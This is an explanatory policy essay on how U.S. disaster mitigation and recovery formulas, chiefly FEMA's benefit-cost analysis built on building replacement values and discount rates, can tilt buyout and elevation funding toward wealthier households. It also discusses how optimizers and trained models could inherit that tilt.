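# How Property-Value Objectives in Disaster Recovery Algorithms Encode Inequity

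## How disaster money is allocated and where algorithms enter

Governments spend money both before and after disasters. They buy and demolish houses that keep flooding, pay to raise or strengthen others, and help people repair storm and fire damage. There is rarely enough money for every request, so officials need a rule for choosing. A common rule measures a project's benefit by the dollars of property damage it will prevent. Under this rule, saving an expensive house counts for more than saving a cheap one, even if the two families would suffer equally. This may direct more public money to people who already have more, and software may continue the pattern if it is built to maximize avoided property damage or trained on past decisions made under the rule.

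Most of the evidence comes from the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes disaster recovery there as fragmented across more than 30 federal entities. The four most relevant to this subject are the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the Army Corps of Engineers.

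### Buyouts, mitigation grants and recovery aid

In a *buyout*, a government purchases a hazard-prone home, demolishes the building and keeps the land open. FEMA's buyouts are voluntary, and owners are generally offered the home's *market value* before the disaster, meaning the price it would have sold for, including land and location, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Floodplain Buyouts*, a briefing for members of Congress. FEMA appears to have paid for most buyouts. HUD pays for others, and the Army Corps sometimes pays for them as part of its own flood projects. Owners wait a long time, as FEMA took 19.5 months on average to commit money from its main post-disaster program. One of Vermont's senators called the purchases there long overdue when FEMA approved their funding in September 2026, according to Cotton's *FEMA approves funding for at least 90 buyouts in Vermont*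 (2026).

A *mitigation grant* pays to reduce damage from future disasters, for example by elevating a house or enlarging a culvert. In law a buyout is one kind of mitigation project and draws on the same grants, though for the household it is a very different thing, since the family leaves. FEMA runs the main programs, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Disaster Assistance* describes:

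- The Hazard Mitigation Grant Program opens after the president declares a major disaster. Its budget for each disaster is a percentage of the other federal disaster grants for that event, up to 15 percent of the first $2 billion and less above that. Some of those other grants repair public buildings, so the cost of damaged property helps to set how much mitigation money a state receives before anyone has scored a project.
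- Flood Mitigation Assistance serves communities that take part in the federal flood insurance program, with particular attention to buildings that have flooded repeatedly.
- Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) awards money by competition, without waiting for a disaster. GAO's *Federal Hazard Mitigation* (2026) recounts its recent troubles: FEMA announced the program's end in April 2025, twenty states sued, a court ordered FEMA to reverse course that December, and FEMA invited applications again in March 2026.

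The Army Corps builds flood defenses under a separate system. Congress funds Corps projects through annual and supplemental appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Flood Resilience and Risk Reduction* explains, so a disaster declaration does not automatically release the money.

*Recovery aid* covers repair, rebuilding and living costs after a disaster. FEMA gives households grants for losses that insurance does not cover. For disasters declared since October 2024, the grants are capped at $43,600 for housing and another $43,600 for other needs. Most households get far less than the cap. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* reports $3.2 billion for 1.2 million individuals and households after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the 2025 Los Angeles fires and the July 2025 Texas floods, an average of under $3,000 each. The Small Business Administration (SBA) also lends creditworthy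 households up to $500,000 to repair a primary residence and up to $100,000 for belongings.

HUD's money comes later and is meant for needs that other federal aid has not met. The Congressional Research Service's *Community Development Block Grants for Disaster Recovery* (2026) puts the total since fiscal year 1993 at more than $111 billion. States and localities spend it on housing, infrastructure and local economies, primarily to benefit residents with low and moderate incomes. HUD had to rely on one-off appropriations for the program until July 2026, when Congress authorized it for three years.

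FEMA's programs may soon change. In May 2026, a council appointed by President Trump recommended that FEMA pay faster and restrict aid to the most damaging events. Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, describes those recommendations as the largest task facing the administrator the Senate confirmed in August. Congress has its own plan, but the House had not voted on it by mid-July, according to Davidson (2026), in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*.

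### The path of an application

A household cannot apply for a FEMA mitigation grant. FEMA's *Property Owners and the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program* explains that an owner who wants a house elevated or bought out has to ask the town or county to include it in a project. The locality writes the application, with a scope of work, a schedule and a cost estimate, and sends it to the state. The state decides which applications to forward to FEMA, which reviews them for cost-effectiveness, technical feasibility and compliance with environmental and historic preservation rules. Approval passes back through the state and the locality to the owner, and FEMA reimburses the work once it is complete. Federal money generally covers up to 75 percent of the bill, and the state, the locality or the owner pays the rest, called the *cost share*.

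Much of the selection therefore happens before FEMA sees any applications. In *The Cost of Cost-Effectiveness*, a RAND study for FEMA, Miller, Clancy and colleagues (2023) found that states have substantial influence over which communities receive money and that FEMA has little control over how states choose. Some towns never apply, perhaps because they have no one to write the application, or because they cannot afford the cost share or the upkeep of the empty lots that buyouts leave behind. A house can miss out without being evaluated by any formula, which makes it harder to blame the formula for the pattern of awards.

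Recovery aid follows a shorter route. Households apply directly to FEMA, online, by telephone or in person, and FEMA's inspection of the home helps determine the award. Loan applications go directly to the SBA. Until 2024, FEMA required some survivors to seek an SBA loan before it would consider them for certain grants. FEMA, the SBA and HUD have no shared application form, and FEMA told GAO in March 2024 that efforts to build one had been unsuccessful. HUD's money passes through another government first. According to the department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2026), Congress appropriates funds, HUD allocates them to a grantee such as a state, and the grantee publishes a plan for public comment, revises it and submits it.

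### What the Stafford Act requires

The main federal disaster law is the Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act. Its mitigation clause, in the U.S. Code's *Hazard mitigation* (2020), lets the president pay up to 75 percent of the cost of a project that the president has judged cost-effective and that substantially protects the area against "future damage, hardship, loss, or suffering". The clause covers a broad list of harms and does not mention property values or set a numerical test.

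FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* defines a cost-effective project as one with a *benefit-cost ratio* of at least 1.0, which is the present value of the project's benefits divided by the present value of its costs. FEMA never waives this requirement, but it accepts shortcuts in some cases, such as when a flood has substantially damaged a house in a mapped flood zone. Miller and colleagues reviewed the legal authorities and concluded that FEMA may interpret "cost-effective" itself and could adopt a different method, as long as its reading of the law is reasonable. If the test is unfair, FEMA could therefore change much of it without waiting for Congress. FEMA's household recovery grants have no benefit-cost test and depend instead on inspected losses, insurance and the grant cap.

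### Objectives, constraints, thresholds and rankings

An *objective* is the quantity that an allocation rule or algorithm is built to maximize or minimize. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable answer must meet, such as staying within a budget, and doing better than it requires earns no extra credit. An *eligibility threshold* is a constraint applied to each project separately, a minimum score the project must reach to be considered. A *ranking* puts projects in order of priority.

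A made-up case shows how much the choice between them matters. Suppose a state has $1 million and four candidate projects.

| Project | Cost | Property damage avoided | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600,000 | $1,200,000 | 2.0 |
| B | $500,000 | $900,000 | 1.8 |
| C | $500,000 | $800,000 | 1.6 |
| D | $400,000 | $360,000 | 0.9 |

A threshold of 1.0 rules out D but doesn't determine which of A, B and C to fund. If the state ranks projects by ratio, it funds A and has $400,000 left, which is too little for B or C. But if the objective is to avoid as much damage as possible within the budget, the best choice is to fund B and C, which together avoid $1.7 million of damage, compared with $1.2 million for A. In symbols, the task is to maximize the sum of *bx* over all eligible projects while keeping the sum of *cx* at or below the budget, where *b* is a project's benefit, *c* is its cost, and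 *x* is 1 if the state funds it and 0 if not.

Suppose that D would protect a street of cheap houses and keep as many families dry as A would. The table doesn't record how many families each would keep dry, and D loses under all three rules. Better arithmetic wouldn't change that, because the problem is how *b* is defined.

FEMA's mitigation grants have mostly used the benefit-cost ratio as a threshold. In the process that Miller and colleagues examined, a project with a higher ratio got no advantage over one that barely passed. BRIC ranked eligible projects on other criteria, such as whether they were infrastructure projects or were in towns with strong building codes, and many applicants seem to have stopped counting benefits once their ratio was slightly above 1. It is therefore inaccurate to describe these grants as maximizing property value. A stronger criticism is that the threshold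 can exclude some communities. GAO has reported that communities with small populations often cannot reach it, though this finding rests partly on what local officials told its auditors. Miller and colleagues found that other federal agencies more often let the ratio count in the final selection, where a bias in the measure would affect how projects rank as well as which ones qualify.

Besides cost-effectiveness, FEMA's *When You Apply* requires every project to reduce future risk, fit the applicable hazard mitigation plan, meet recent building codes where these apply, and satisfy environmental and preservation rules.

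### Three ways software enters

Applicants routinely use software to compute the official formula. They enter documented values into FEMA's BCA Toolkit, which runs in a Microsoft Excel file, and it calculates the benefit-cost ratio. Any bias in the result comes from the formula and the values that people enter.

An algorithm can also search for the allocation that scores best. Officials can compare combinations of four projects by hand, but forty projects allow about a trillion combinations, so they would need an optimizer, a program that looks for the combination with the highest total measured benefit. The benefit measure then becomes a true objective, and a small difference in how it values two streets, which a threshold might have ignored, can decide which street gets the money.

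The remaining possibility is a machine-learning model that predicts damage or need from data such as aerial photographs or past claims, after training on cases where the outcome is known. The recorded outcome, called the *training label*, is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A model trained on the dollar cost of past repairs learns to predict repair costs, even if its users call the output "need." A model trained on past approvals learns to reproduce the habits of the officials who granted them, including habits that no formula required.

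### The argument in four premises

The case against property-value objectives runs together several claims that need different evidence.

1. *The formulas count property dollars.* This is a question about manuals and software: which benefits go into the calculation, and how much of the total depends on what a building is worth.
2. *Property dollars are a poor measure of harm.* It has to be shown that two households can lose the same number of dollars and be hurt very differently, or be hurt alike at very different dollar losses.
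3. *Money has followed the formulas.* Records of buyouts, grants and aid have to show the tilt, and the formula has to be a cause of it, alongside cost shares, local capacity and the preferences of states.
4. *Algorithms inherit them.* Optimizers and trained models have to reproduce the tilt in practice, and someone has to be using them, or be about to, where money is at stake.

Each of these claims could be wrong independently of the others. If the formulas count property value but the money doesn't follow it, the flaw does little harm. If wealthier places get more because they have better grant writers, a new formula will disappoint its supporters. If algorithms can use a measure other than property value, the same software could help correct the inequity. The programs also differ in how far aid can rise with the value of a home. FEMA caps its household grants, while an SBA loan can be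 more than ten times that cap.

The conclusion that all this is inequitable is ambiguous. "Inequity" can mean *unequal treatment of equal need*, where two families in the same situation get different help, or *failure to favor greater need*, where the family in the worse situation gets no more than the other. Both meanings depend on what counts as need. If need is the cost of repair, a rule that pays in proportion to repair costs treats equal need equally by definition, so a critic has to argue that repair cost is the wrong measure of need.

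The two standards can conflict. Starting in fiscal year 2022, FEMA could help a competitive applicant prepare its benefit-cost analysis if the community scored 0.8 or higher on the Social Vulnerability Index, a federal measure that FEMA used to identify disadvantaged areas. The policy favors communities with greater need, but two equally poor families can have different chances of a grant if one lives in a community that scores 0.81 and the other in one that scores 0.79.

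## The cost-benefit formula and the value of the building

The first premise, that the formulas count property dollars, is mostly true of FEMA's mitigation grants. FEMA values a building at the cost of rebuilding it, excluding the land and location, but protecting a large or well-built house still counts as a larger benefit than protecting a small one. How much this matters depends on whether the government is raising the house or buying it, and many applicants can avoid the full calculation.

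### From water levels to a ratio

For a house beside a river, the applicant starts by entering the expected water levels of the 10-, 50-, 100- and 500-year floods, according to FEMA's training manual *BCAs for Flood Mitigation Projects* (2019). These names are misleading, because a 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and a 26 percent chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The applicant also enters the height of the lowest floor. Subtracting the floor height from the water level gives the depth of water in the house, and even small errors in the floor height can change the result a good deal.

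A *depth-damage curve* converts the flood depth into a percentage of the building lost. Separate curves cover one-story, two-story, split-level and manufactured homes, and houses with and without basements. The software then multiplies the percentage by the *building replacement value*, the cost of building a structure with the same function. It calculates this value from the floor area and a cost per square foot. Above a certain level of damage, 50 percent for most buildings, demolishing the house makes more economic sense than repairing it, and the formula counts the whole building as lost.

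The next step weights the damage from each possible flood by that flood's probability to get the *expected annual damage*. Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers, for a house that smaller floods don't reach.

| Highest flood in the year | Chance | Average damage, share of building value | Chance × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 10-year and 50-year levels | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Between the 50-year and 100-year levels | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
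| Above the 100-year level | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The expected annual damage is the sum of the last column, which is 5 percent of the building's value. This house loses nothing in nine years out of ten, and in a bad year it loses far more than 5 percent of its value.

The analyst repeats the calculation for the house as it would stand after the project, and the difference between the two results is the yearly benefit. After a buyout, there is no damage to count because the building has been removed.

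Most of these savings lie in the future, so the formula reduces them to a present value using a *discount rate*. If the rate is *r* and the project lasts *n* years, the present value of saving one dollar every year is

*a* = (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) / *r*

At 7 percent over 30 years, *a* is 12.41, so a saving of $1 a year is worth $12.41 today. FEMA sets standard lifetimes, and City of Fayetteville's *Wayland Drive Drainage Improvements*, a grant application from North Carolina, reproduces the list: 30 years for elevating a home and 100 years for a buyout. The last step divides by the project's cost, including upkeep:

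ratio = (*V* × *s* × *a* + other benefits) / *C*

*V* is the building replacement value, *s* is the share of it that the project saves in an average year, and *C* is the cost. Doubling *V* doubles the main benefit if nothing else changes.

Flood maps and water levels are often missing, especially for drainage projects, and applicants can then use records of past damage. This method may count against older housing because FEMA estimates how often floods happen from the number of years under study, which by default starts with the year the building was built. Suppose two neighboring houses, one built in 2006 and the other in 1956, flooded on the same three occasions since 2010. The floods will look rarer at the older house, and its benefit-cost ratio will be lower, unless the applicant can show that local water flow has changed.

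### Replacement value and market value

FEMA's manual states that replacement value "is not the same as the current market value". The Washington Military Department's *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Flood Mitigation Projects*, a guide for applicants in Washington State, tells them never to use appraised, tax or market value. Suppose that two houses are each 1,500 square feet, but one would sell for $900,000 in a suburb and the other for $120,000 in a declining mill town. FEMA's software uses a default rebuilding cost of $100 per square foot, so it values both at $150,000. This part of FEMA's formula therefore does not reward neighborhoods for being expensive.

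The default favors bigger houses because it multiplies $100 by the floor area in square feet. The Washington Military Department calls $100 "somewhat low" and suggests other sources for the figure, such as a commercial cost guide or a signed estimate from a local contractor. If the owner in the suburb documents a cost of $250 per square foot, the building's value rises to $375,000 and the benefit becomes two and a half times as large. The owner in the mill town could probably document more than $100 as well, but someone has to know the option exists and gather the evidence. Better materials and higher local wages also raise the documented figure, and both are more common in rich places.

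Wealth also affects the calculation through the value of a home's contents. For homes on the standard river curves, the software applies a separate damage curve for belongings to the building's replacement value, so it assumes that a more valuable house contains more valuable belongings. Applicants can use insurance records, appraisals or receipts instead. For rented homes, they may count the landlord's lost rent, which is higher where rents are higher, but they can't also claim the tenant's costs of living elsewhere.

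One input, the demolition threshold, can instead raise the benefit of protecting a run-down house. FEMA allows a threshold of 20 or 30 percent for older, "somewhat substandard" buildings, so a shallower flood counts as a total loss. To use this lower threshold, the applicant needs a signed letter from an appraiser, building inspector or similar professional.

### What else counts as a benefit

Several other benefits depend on people instead of buildings. FEMA counts the cost of living elsewhere while a house is uninhabitable, based on the number of residents and the federal government's daily rates for meals and lodging (the standard lodging rate in the 2019 manual was $94). Until 2013 FEMA based this cost on the size of the house, according to its *Standard Economic Values Methodology Report* (2023), so the change removed one link between benefits and property. FEMA also puts a dollar value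 on mental stress and anxiety for each resident, and its social benefits rise with the number of residents who work full time. On these items, a family of five in a small house can have higher benefits than a couple in a large one, though a retired couple will have lower benefits than a working couple.

For buyouts, applicants can also count the environmental value of the open land, which depends on its acreage and future use, and savings on street maintenance and flood insurance administration. FEMA's *Resources to Support Benefit-Cost Analysis* describes a policy that let applicants count this environmental value whatever the project's benefit-cost ratio. Previously, the ratio had to reach a threshold first. The policy ran from September 2020 to March 2023, when FEMA archived it.

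Public works projects can pass the cost-benefit test without counting house values. In the Washington Military Department's worked example, a town replaces an undersized culvert with a bridge. Closing the road would cause 17,254 detours a day, and the software values that delay at $124,062 per day.

In principle, the calculation should include deaths and injuries, but the Washington Military Department reports that FEMA has approved very few flood analyses that include them, because floods usually come with some warning. For a flood-prone house, damage to the building and its contents is therefore likely to account for the largest numbers in a typical analysis.

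### Two houses

Two hypothetical houses each have expected annual damage equal to 5 percent of their building value. House A has a building value of $400,000 and is in an area where the median household income is $160,000. House B has a building value of $100,000 and is in an area where the median is $40,000. The expected annual loss is $20,000 for House A and $5,000 for House B, but both losses equal one eighth of the local median income.

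Elevating either house costs $90,000 and prevents all of the damage for 30 years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, and leaving other benefits aside for now, elevating House A brings benefits worth $248,000, for a benefit-cost ratio of 2.76. Elevating House B brings $62,000, for a ratio of 0.69. Only House A meets FEMA's threshold of 1.0.

For houses with this flood risk and elevation cost, the threshold for passing is a building value of about $145,000. At FEMA's default rate, that is the value of a 1,450-square-foot house.

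Benefits counted per person could close House B's gap of $28,000 in present value, but they would have to be fairly large, about $2,250 a year. Suppose every damaging flood, with a 10 percent chance each year, forces the family into a hotel for 90 days at $94 a day. Avoiding that adds $846 a year to the expected benefit, or $10,500 in present value, which closes a little over a third of the gap. Meals, stress and lost work might close the rest. Counting avoided damage to contents would also raise House B's benefits, but by default it would raise House A's four times as much.

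### Why a buyout is different

Suppose the government buys each house for its building value plus $30,000, which covers demolition, legal fees and a cheap lot. Discounted at 7 percent over 100 years, the benefits are $285,000 for House A and $71,000 for House B. The costs are $430,000 and $130,000, so the benefit-cost ratios are 0.66 and 0.55.

House A's advantage almost disappears in a buyout, because the building's value is part of both the benefit and the cost and nearly cancels out. An elevation costs the same whatever the house is worth, so its benefit-cost ratio rises with the building's value. House A keeps a small advantage because the fixed $30,000 is a larger share of the total cost when the house is cheaper.

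Neither house passes the cost-benefit test. At this flood risk, the ratio can't rise above 0.71 however expensive the house is, because the cost grows along with the benefit. To justify a buyout, expected annual damage would have to be about 7.5 percent of the home's value for House A and about 9.1 percent for House B, so the poorer family would have to face somewhat more flood risk to get the same offer.

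Real buyouts complicate this further because the government pays market value, which includes the land, while the formula credits only the cost of rebuilding. If House A sits on a lot worth $300,000 and the other costs stay the same, its ratio drops to about 0.39. If House B is in a depressed town and sells for only $50,000, the total cost falls to $80,000 and its ratio rises to 0.89. Under the full formula, a buyout can therefore score higher in a poor area than in a rich one. Critics of property-value objectives have to specify which kind of project they mean, since an argument that holds for elevations can fail or even reverse for buyouts.

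### The discount rate

The results also depend heavily on the discount rate, which has changed twice in recent years. The White House Office of Management and Budget sets the rate for benefit-cost analyses of federal programs in Circular A-94. A November 2023 revision lowered it from the 7 percent set in 1992 to 3.1 percent, and FEMA adopted the lower rate for its mitigation projects the following year. *FEMA Streamlines Benefit-Cost Analysis in Hazard Mitigation Grant Programs*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers, describes other changes that came with the lower rate, including weights that raised the counted value of buildings in lower-income areas.

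On 8 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget revoked the 2023 revision and restored the 1992 circular, with its 7 percent rate. In a June bulletin, FEMA (2025) announced that every mitigation project it had not awarded by 8 April had to use the higher rate. The rate was still 7 percent in April 2026, according to a webinar for applicants by the consultancy Tidal Basin (2026).

For the two houses, the change looks like this.

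| Project | House A at 7% | House B at 7% | House A at 3.1% | House B at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation, 30 years | 2.76 | 0.69 | 4.30 | 1.07 |
| Buyout, 100 years | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1.43 | 1.18 |

At 3.1 percent all four projects pass, and at 7 percent only the elevation of House A does. The lower rate multiplies both elevation ratios by 1.56, so House A still scores four times as high as House B, but House B's elevation passes the threshold too. With these costs and this risk, the return to 7 percent excludes elevations of houses worth between about $93,000 and $145,000. Cheaper houses fail even at 3.1 percent, and more expensive ones still pass at 7 percent.

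The effect on buyouts is larger because their benefits are spread over a century. A dollar saved 100 years from now is worth about a tenth of a cent today at 7 percent and nearly 5 cents at 3.1 percent. For a buyout, the 7 percent rate disqualifies House A as well.

Berlin (2025) reports in *Since the historic floods of 2023, few Vermont residents have buyout money* that Vermont officials learned in late May 2025 that FEMA had changed its cost test in early April. They reworked almost 100 buyout applications, all of which were still active in July. The state's hazard mitigation officer described the new rule as "a giant brick wall". By mid-July, only eight of the 264 properties in the state's FEMA buyout applications had led to a payment, but the discount rate doesn't fully explain this. FEMA's approvals had already stalled in February, and its buyouts were slow long before then. The case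 more clearly shows that a state with capable staff could adapt its applications to the new test, while a small town working alone might have given up.

### Shortcuts around the full calculation

Many projects never go through the arithmetic above. FEMA publishes *pre-calculated benefits*, standard amounts based on studies of similar projects. It accepts a buyout or elevation as cost-effective if the project costs no more than the standard amount. If an application covers several houses, the average cost per house must meet this test. The applicant must still document the costs but doesn't need to estimate the flood damage.

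The amounts have changed with the discount rate. In 2019, FEMA allowed $276,000 for a buyout and $175,000 for an elevation. In April 2024, with the discount rate still at 7 percent, the buyout figure was $360,000. By that November, FEMA's *How to Complete a Streamlined BCA* listed $775,411 for a buyout and $355,522 for an elevation. The lower discount rate accounts for the whole increase in the buyout figure from April to November, because a steady yearly benefit worth $360,000 over 100 years at 7 percent is worth $775,411 at 3.1 percent. By the same method, the elevation figure would be about $228,000 at 7 percent.

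FEMA took the table down to update it after the rate went back up. The current amounts took effect on 8 April 2025 and reflect both the 7 percent rate and inflation, so they should be somewhat above $360,000 for a buyout and $228,000 for an elevation, but far below the amounts of late 2024.

This route nearly reverses the bias in the full formula. A buyout of House B costs $130,000 and has a standard benefit of $360,000, so its ratio is 2.77, compared with 0.55 in the full analysis. A buyout of House A would cost $430,000 and fail on its own, but if one application covers both houses, the average cost is $280,000 and both pass. Elevating either house also passes, with a ratio of 2.53 for each, because FEMA credits both with the same benefit. Building value still has a small effect through a location factor, which lets applicants raise the standard benefit where construction is expensive.

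The main condition is that the house is in a Special Flood Hazard Area, which FEMA maps as having at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Buyouts outside the zone can use the standard amount if the house has a record of repeated flood losses. Other houses outside it generally need the full analysis, and FEMA acknowledges that these buyouts are often the hardest to justify because flood data are lacking. FEMA's maps also leave out flooding caused by heavy rain overwhelming the drains. A cheap house on a badly drained street may therefore need the full analysis, the version of the test least favorable to it, while an identical house on a mapped riverbank is exempt from it.

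Another shortcut applies to buyouts of *substantially damaged* homes, where repairs would cost at least half of the home's market value before the damage. If the building is in a river floodplain and a local official certifies the damage, FEMA treats the buyout as cost-effective. The applicant then enters benefits equal to the costs, which gives a ratio of 1.0. The damage can have any cause, including fire.

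The rules use market value directly here, and this can favor poorer places. A house that would cost $150,000 to rebuild but would sell for only $75,000 counts as substantially damaged once repairs reach $37,500, a quarter of the rebuilding cost. If the same building were worth $300,000 in a better location, repairs would have to reach $150,000. However, the rule helps only after a disaster, and it helps only owners who are ready to leave.

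FEMA has also accepted a written case supported by data, instead of a full analysis, for projects costing less than $1 million. It introduced this option in some programs in 2023 and extended it in 2024. When FEMA updated its main guidance for the 7 percent rate, it listed only pre-calculated benefits and substantial damage as alternatives to the full analysis, so the written option may no longer be available.

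FEMA's priorities can also favor less expensive houses. *FY 26 Flood Mitigation Assistance Swift Current* (2026), FEMA's notice for a $600 million program that protects insured homes after floods, allows officials to give higher priority to single-family homes with a building value below $750,000. They may give lower priority to applications in which the federal share averages more than $750,000 per buyout or $250,000 per elevation. Houses A and B are both worth well under $750,000, so the building-value rule doesn't help House B compete with House A. The program also lets states with larger insurance claims reserve more money. A state can reserve the maximum of $40 million only if it had at least $5 million in paid claims over the previous year and at least 500 new claims from the flood. The dollar value of insured property losses therefore affects how much a state can reserve before anyone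 compares its houses.

### The Army Corps method

The Army Corps and FEMA both estimate yearly flood damage by combining flood probabilities with building values, and FEMA's software uses the Corps's generic depth-damage curve by default for river floods. The Corps has traditionally used *depreciated* replacement value, which deducts for a building's age and condition. An old house therefore counts for less than a new one of the same size, even if its owner would have to pay full price for new materials to rebuild it.

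The bigger difference is that the Corps has long used the result to choose among designs, while FEMA usually uses it only as a threshold test. Corps planners have looked for the design with the greatest net benefit (benefits minus costs) to the national economy, which makes avoided damage part of the objective. A rule that took effect in January 2025 told the Corps to consider social and environmental effects alongside economic ones. Federal guidance on benefit-cost analysis has changed since then, and the rule may have changed with it.

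Ranking projects by net benefit puts cheaper property at a greater disadvantage than ranking them by benefit-cost ratio. At 3.1 percent, both elevations pass FEMA's test, and House A's ratio is four times House B's. After the $90,000 cost is subtracted from each, House A's net benefit is about $297,000 and House B's is about $6,700. A planner who can afford only one elevation and wants the greatest net benefit will therefore value House A's 44 times as highly.

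## Is property value a fair measure of what people lose?

The dollar value of damage is a fairly good measure of what it costs to repair a building, but a poor measure of how badly a disaster hurts the people inside. Economists who defend the measure usually know this, but they argue that damage is easy to check, that the winners from a project could compensate the losers, that taxes are a better way to help the poor, and that preventing expensive damage saves public money.

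### Damage is easy to check

Inspectors can measure a floor and price a wall, but they can't observe how much a flood would upset a family. Dollar values also let officials compare a levee, a culvert and a house elevation on the same scale. Headwaters Economics, a research group that wants FEMA to rely less on benefit-cost analysis, accepts that numbers can make decisions more objective and less contentious. In principle, people can also challenge a formula's assumptions. But agencies don't usually publish their analyses of individual projects, according to *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Liscow and Sunstein, 2023).

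The need for checkable evidence is a good reason to measure something observable, but that doesn't have to be dollars, because inspectors can also count homes and residents. McGee (2021), in *A Place Worth Protecting*, gives the example of a $5 million seawall that would pass the cost-benefit test if it protected ten $500,000 homes but fail if it protected forty-nine $100,000 homes. A simple count of homes would treat an inch of water in a hallway the same as a collapsed roof, but officials can measure water depth too. Charlotte-Mecklenburg County in North Carolina scores homes partly on how high the water gets.

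### The winners could compensate the losers

The federal government's guidance, the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), bases the value of a benefit on *willingness to pay*, the most that people would give up to get it. It justifies maximizing net benefits on the grounds that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, which economists call the *Kaldor-Hicks test*. A 2023 revision replaced efficiency with social welfare as the goal, but the budget director's memo, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), restored the 1992 text. The circular exempts water projects, so it applies to FEMA's analyses but not to the Army Corps's flood defenses.

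Suppose a state can afford to elevate only one of the two houses from the previous section, House A with its $400,000 building or House B with its $100,000 one. Elevating House A prevents damage with a present value of $248,000, and elevating House B prevents $62,000. If the state elevates House A, House A's owner could pay House B's owner $62,000 and be left with a gain of $186,000. If it elevates House B, the $62,000 gain would be too small to compensate House A's owner for the $248,000 forgone, so House A is the better choice under the test.

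In reality, House A's owner pays nothing. The circular calls for agencies to report whether such compensation occurs, but Liscow and Sunstein know of no federal spending analysis that has done so, and FEMA has no authority to collect the money. Liscow led the 2023 revision at the White House and Sunstein advised on it, so they are defending their own work. Still, the circular's text supports their account of the premise, and it seems unlikely that a flood grant would require its recipient to compensate the neighbors.

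Defenders can answer that wins and losses even out over many projects, but that requires the losers to change from one project to the next. Liscow, in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), distinguishes efficient policies that benefit rich and poor equally from "rich-biased" ones, which give more to the rich without charging them for it. House elevations look rich-biased, because the state would choose House A over House B every time.

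Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. A family earning $40,000 can't offer as much for a dry house as a family earning $160,000, however badly it wants one. FEMA's formula partly avoids this problem by using the cost of rebuilding instead of the sale price. If House B would sell for only $50,000 but cost $100,000 to rebuild, FEMA would still count $100,000. A stricter application of the efficiency argument could therefore be harsher on depressed towns than FEMA's formula.

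### Taxes are a better way to redistribute

Even if the formula favors the rich, many economists would keep it and help the poor through taxes and cash payments. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) make the classic version of this argument in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. They imagine high earners who pay 30 percent income tax and lose another 1 percent of their income to the poor through an inefficient legal rule. These earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 31 percent tax, so their incentive to work is the same. But because the legal rule also wastes resources, the government could drop it, raise the tax to 31 percent, give the extra revenue to the poor, and have something left over to make everyone better off.

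Liscow and Sunstein apply the argument to a levee that costs $10 million and saves 100 houses worth $90,000 each. The families would rather have $9.5 million in cash than a levee worth $9 million to them, and taxpayers would save $500,000.

However, nobody is offering those families $9.5 million. FEMA can't give it to them, and Congress is unlikely to. Liscow and Sunstein add that voters seem more willing to pay for necessities than to hand out cash. They also question whether giving rich and poor an equal chance at a grant is redistribution, since it only looks that way to someone who takes the efficient allocation as the baseline.

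Kaplow and Shavell anticipated the complaint that real taxes redistribute too little. They doubted that courts could shift much income without legislators noticing, and they left open whether courts should try. They later accepted that some departures from efficient rules could help the tax system redistribute, though only very indirectly. Their concern about courts applies less to disaster grants, which Congress itself created to reduce "hardship" and "suffering" as well as damage. The tax argument is good advice for a legislature that is redesigning taxes and welfare together, but it is less useful to an official who has a fixed grant budget and cannot give people cash.

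### Preventing expensive damage saves public money

McGee points out that FEMA helps pay for recovery, so the agency has a financial interest in protecting high-value property. This argument is most convincing for homes with federal flood insurance, where claims rise with the damage up to the policy's limit. The insurance program owed $24.6 billion by 2017, before Congress canceled $16 billion of the debt.

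It is much less convincing for uninsured homes. Suppose a flood destroys 40 percent of each building, which costs House A's owner $160,000 and House B's owner $40,000. FEMA's housing grant is capped at $43,600, so the government would save at most $43,600 by protecting House A and $40,000 by protecting House B. If the flood destroyed both houses completely, the maximum saving would be $43,600 for each. Owners may also get federal loans, but they have to repay them.

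This defense conflicts with the circular, which bases the analysis of programs like these on benefits to society instead of savings to the federal government. A formula meant to save the Treasury money would count expected federal payments and ignore damage owners pay for themselves.

### Why the same dollar loss hurts a poorer household more

The most basic objection to measuring loss in dollars is that a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. If two families each lose $20,000, the one that earns $160,000 can cut back on saving and travel, while the one that earns $40,000 may have to choose between rent and food.

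Suppose the families in Houses A and B earn their areas' median incomes, $160,000 and $40,000. Their expected yearly losses of $20,000 and $5,000 are the same share of income, 12.5 percent, but the formula counts House A's loss four times as heavily. A common assumption is that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, in which case equal percentage losses do equal harm:

ln(160,000) − ln(140,000) = ln(40,000) − ln(35,000) ≈ 0.134

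If this is right, the two families suffer equally, and the formula overstates House A's loss fourfold relative to House B's. The 2023 circular assumed that the value of a dollar falls even faster as income rises, and used that assumption to set optional weights on benefits. On that assumption, House B's smaller loss hurts about 1.7 times as much as House A's.

Yearly averages also obscure how suddenly losses come. A flood that destroys 40 percent of the building costs each family a full year's income. A family with savings, insurance or good credit can spread that cost over a decade, while a family without them has to bear it all at once. Comparing incomes alone therefore probably understates the difference.

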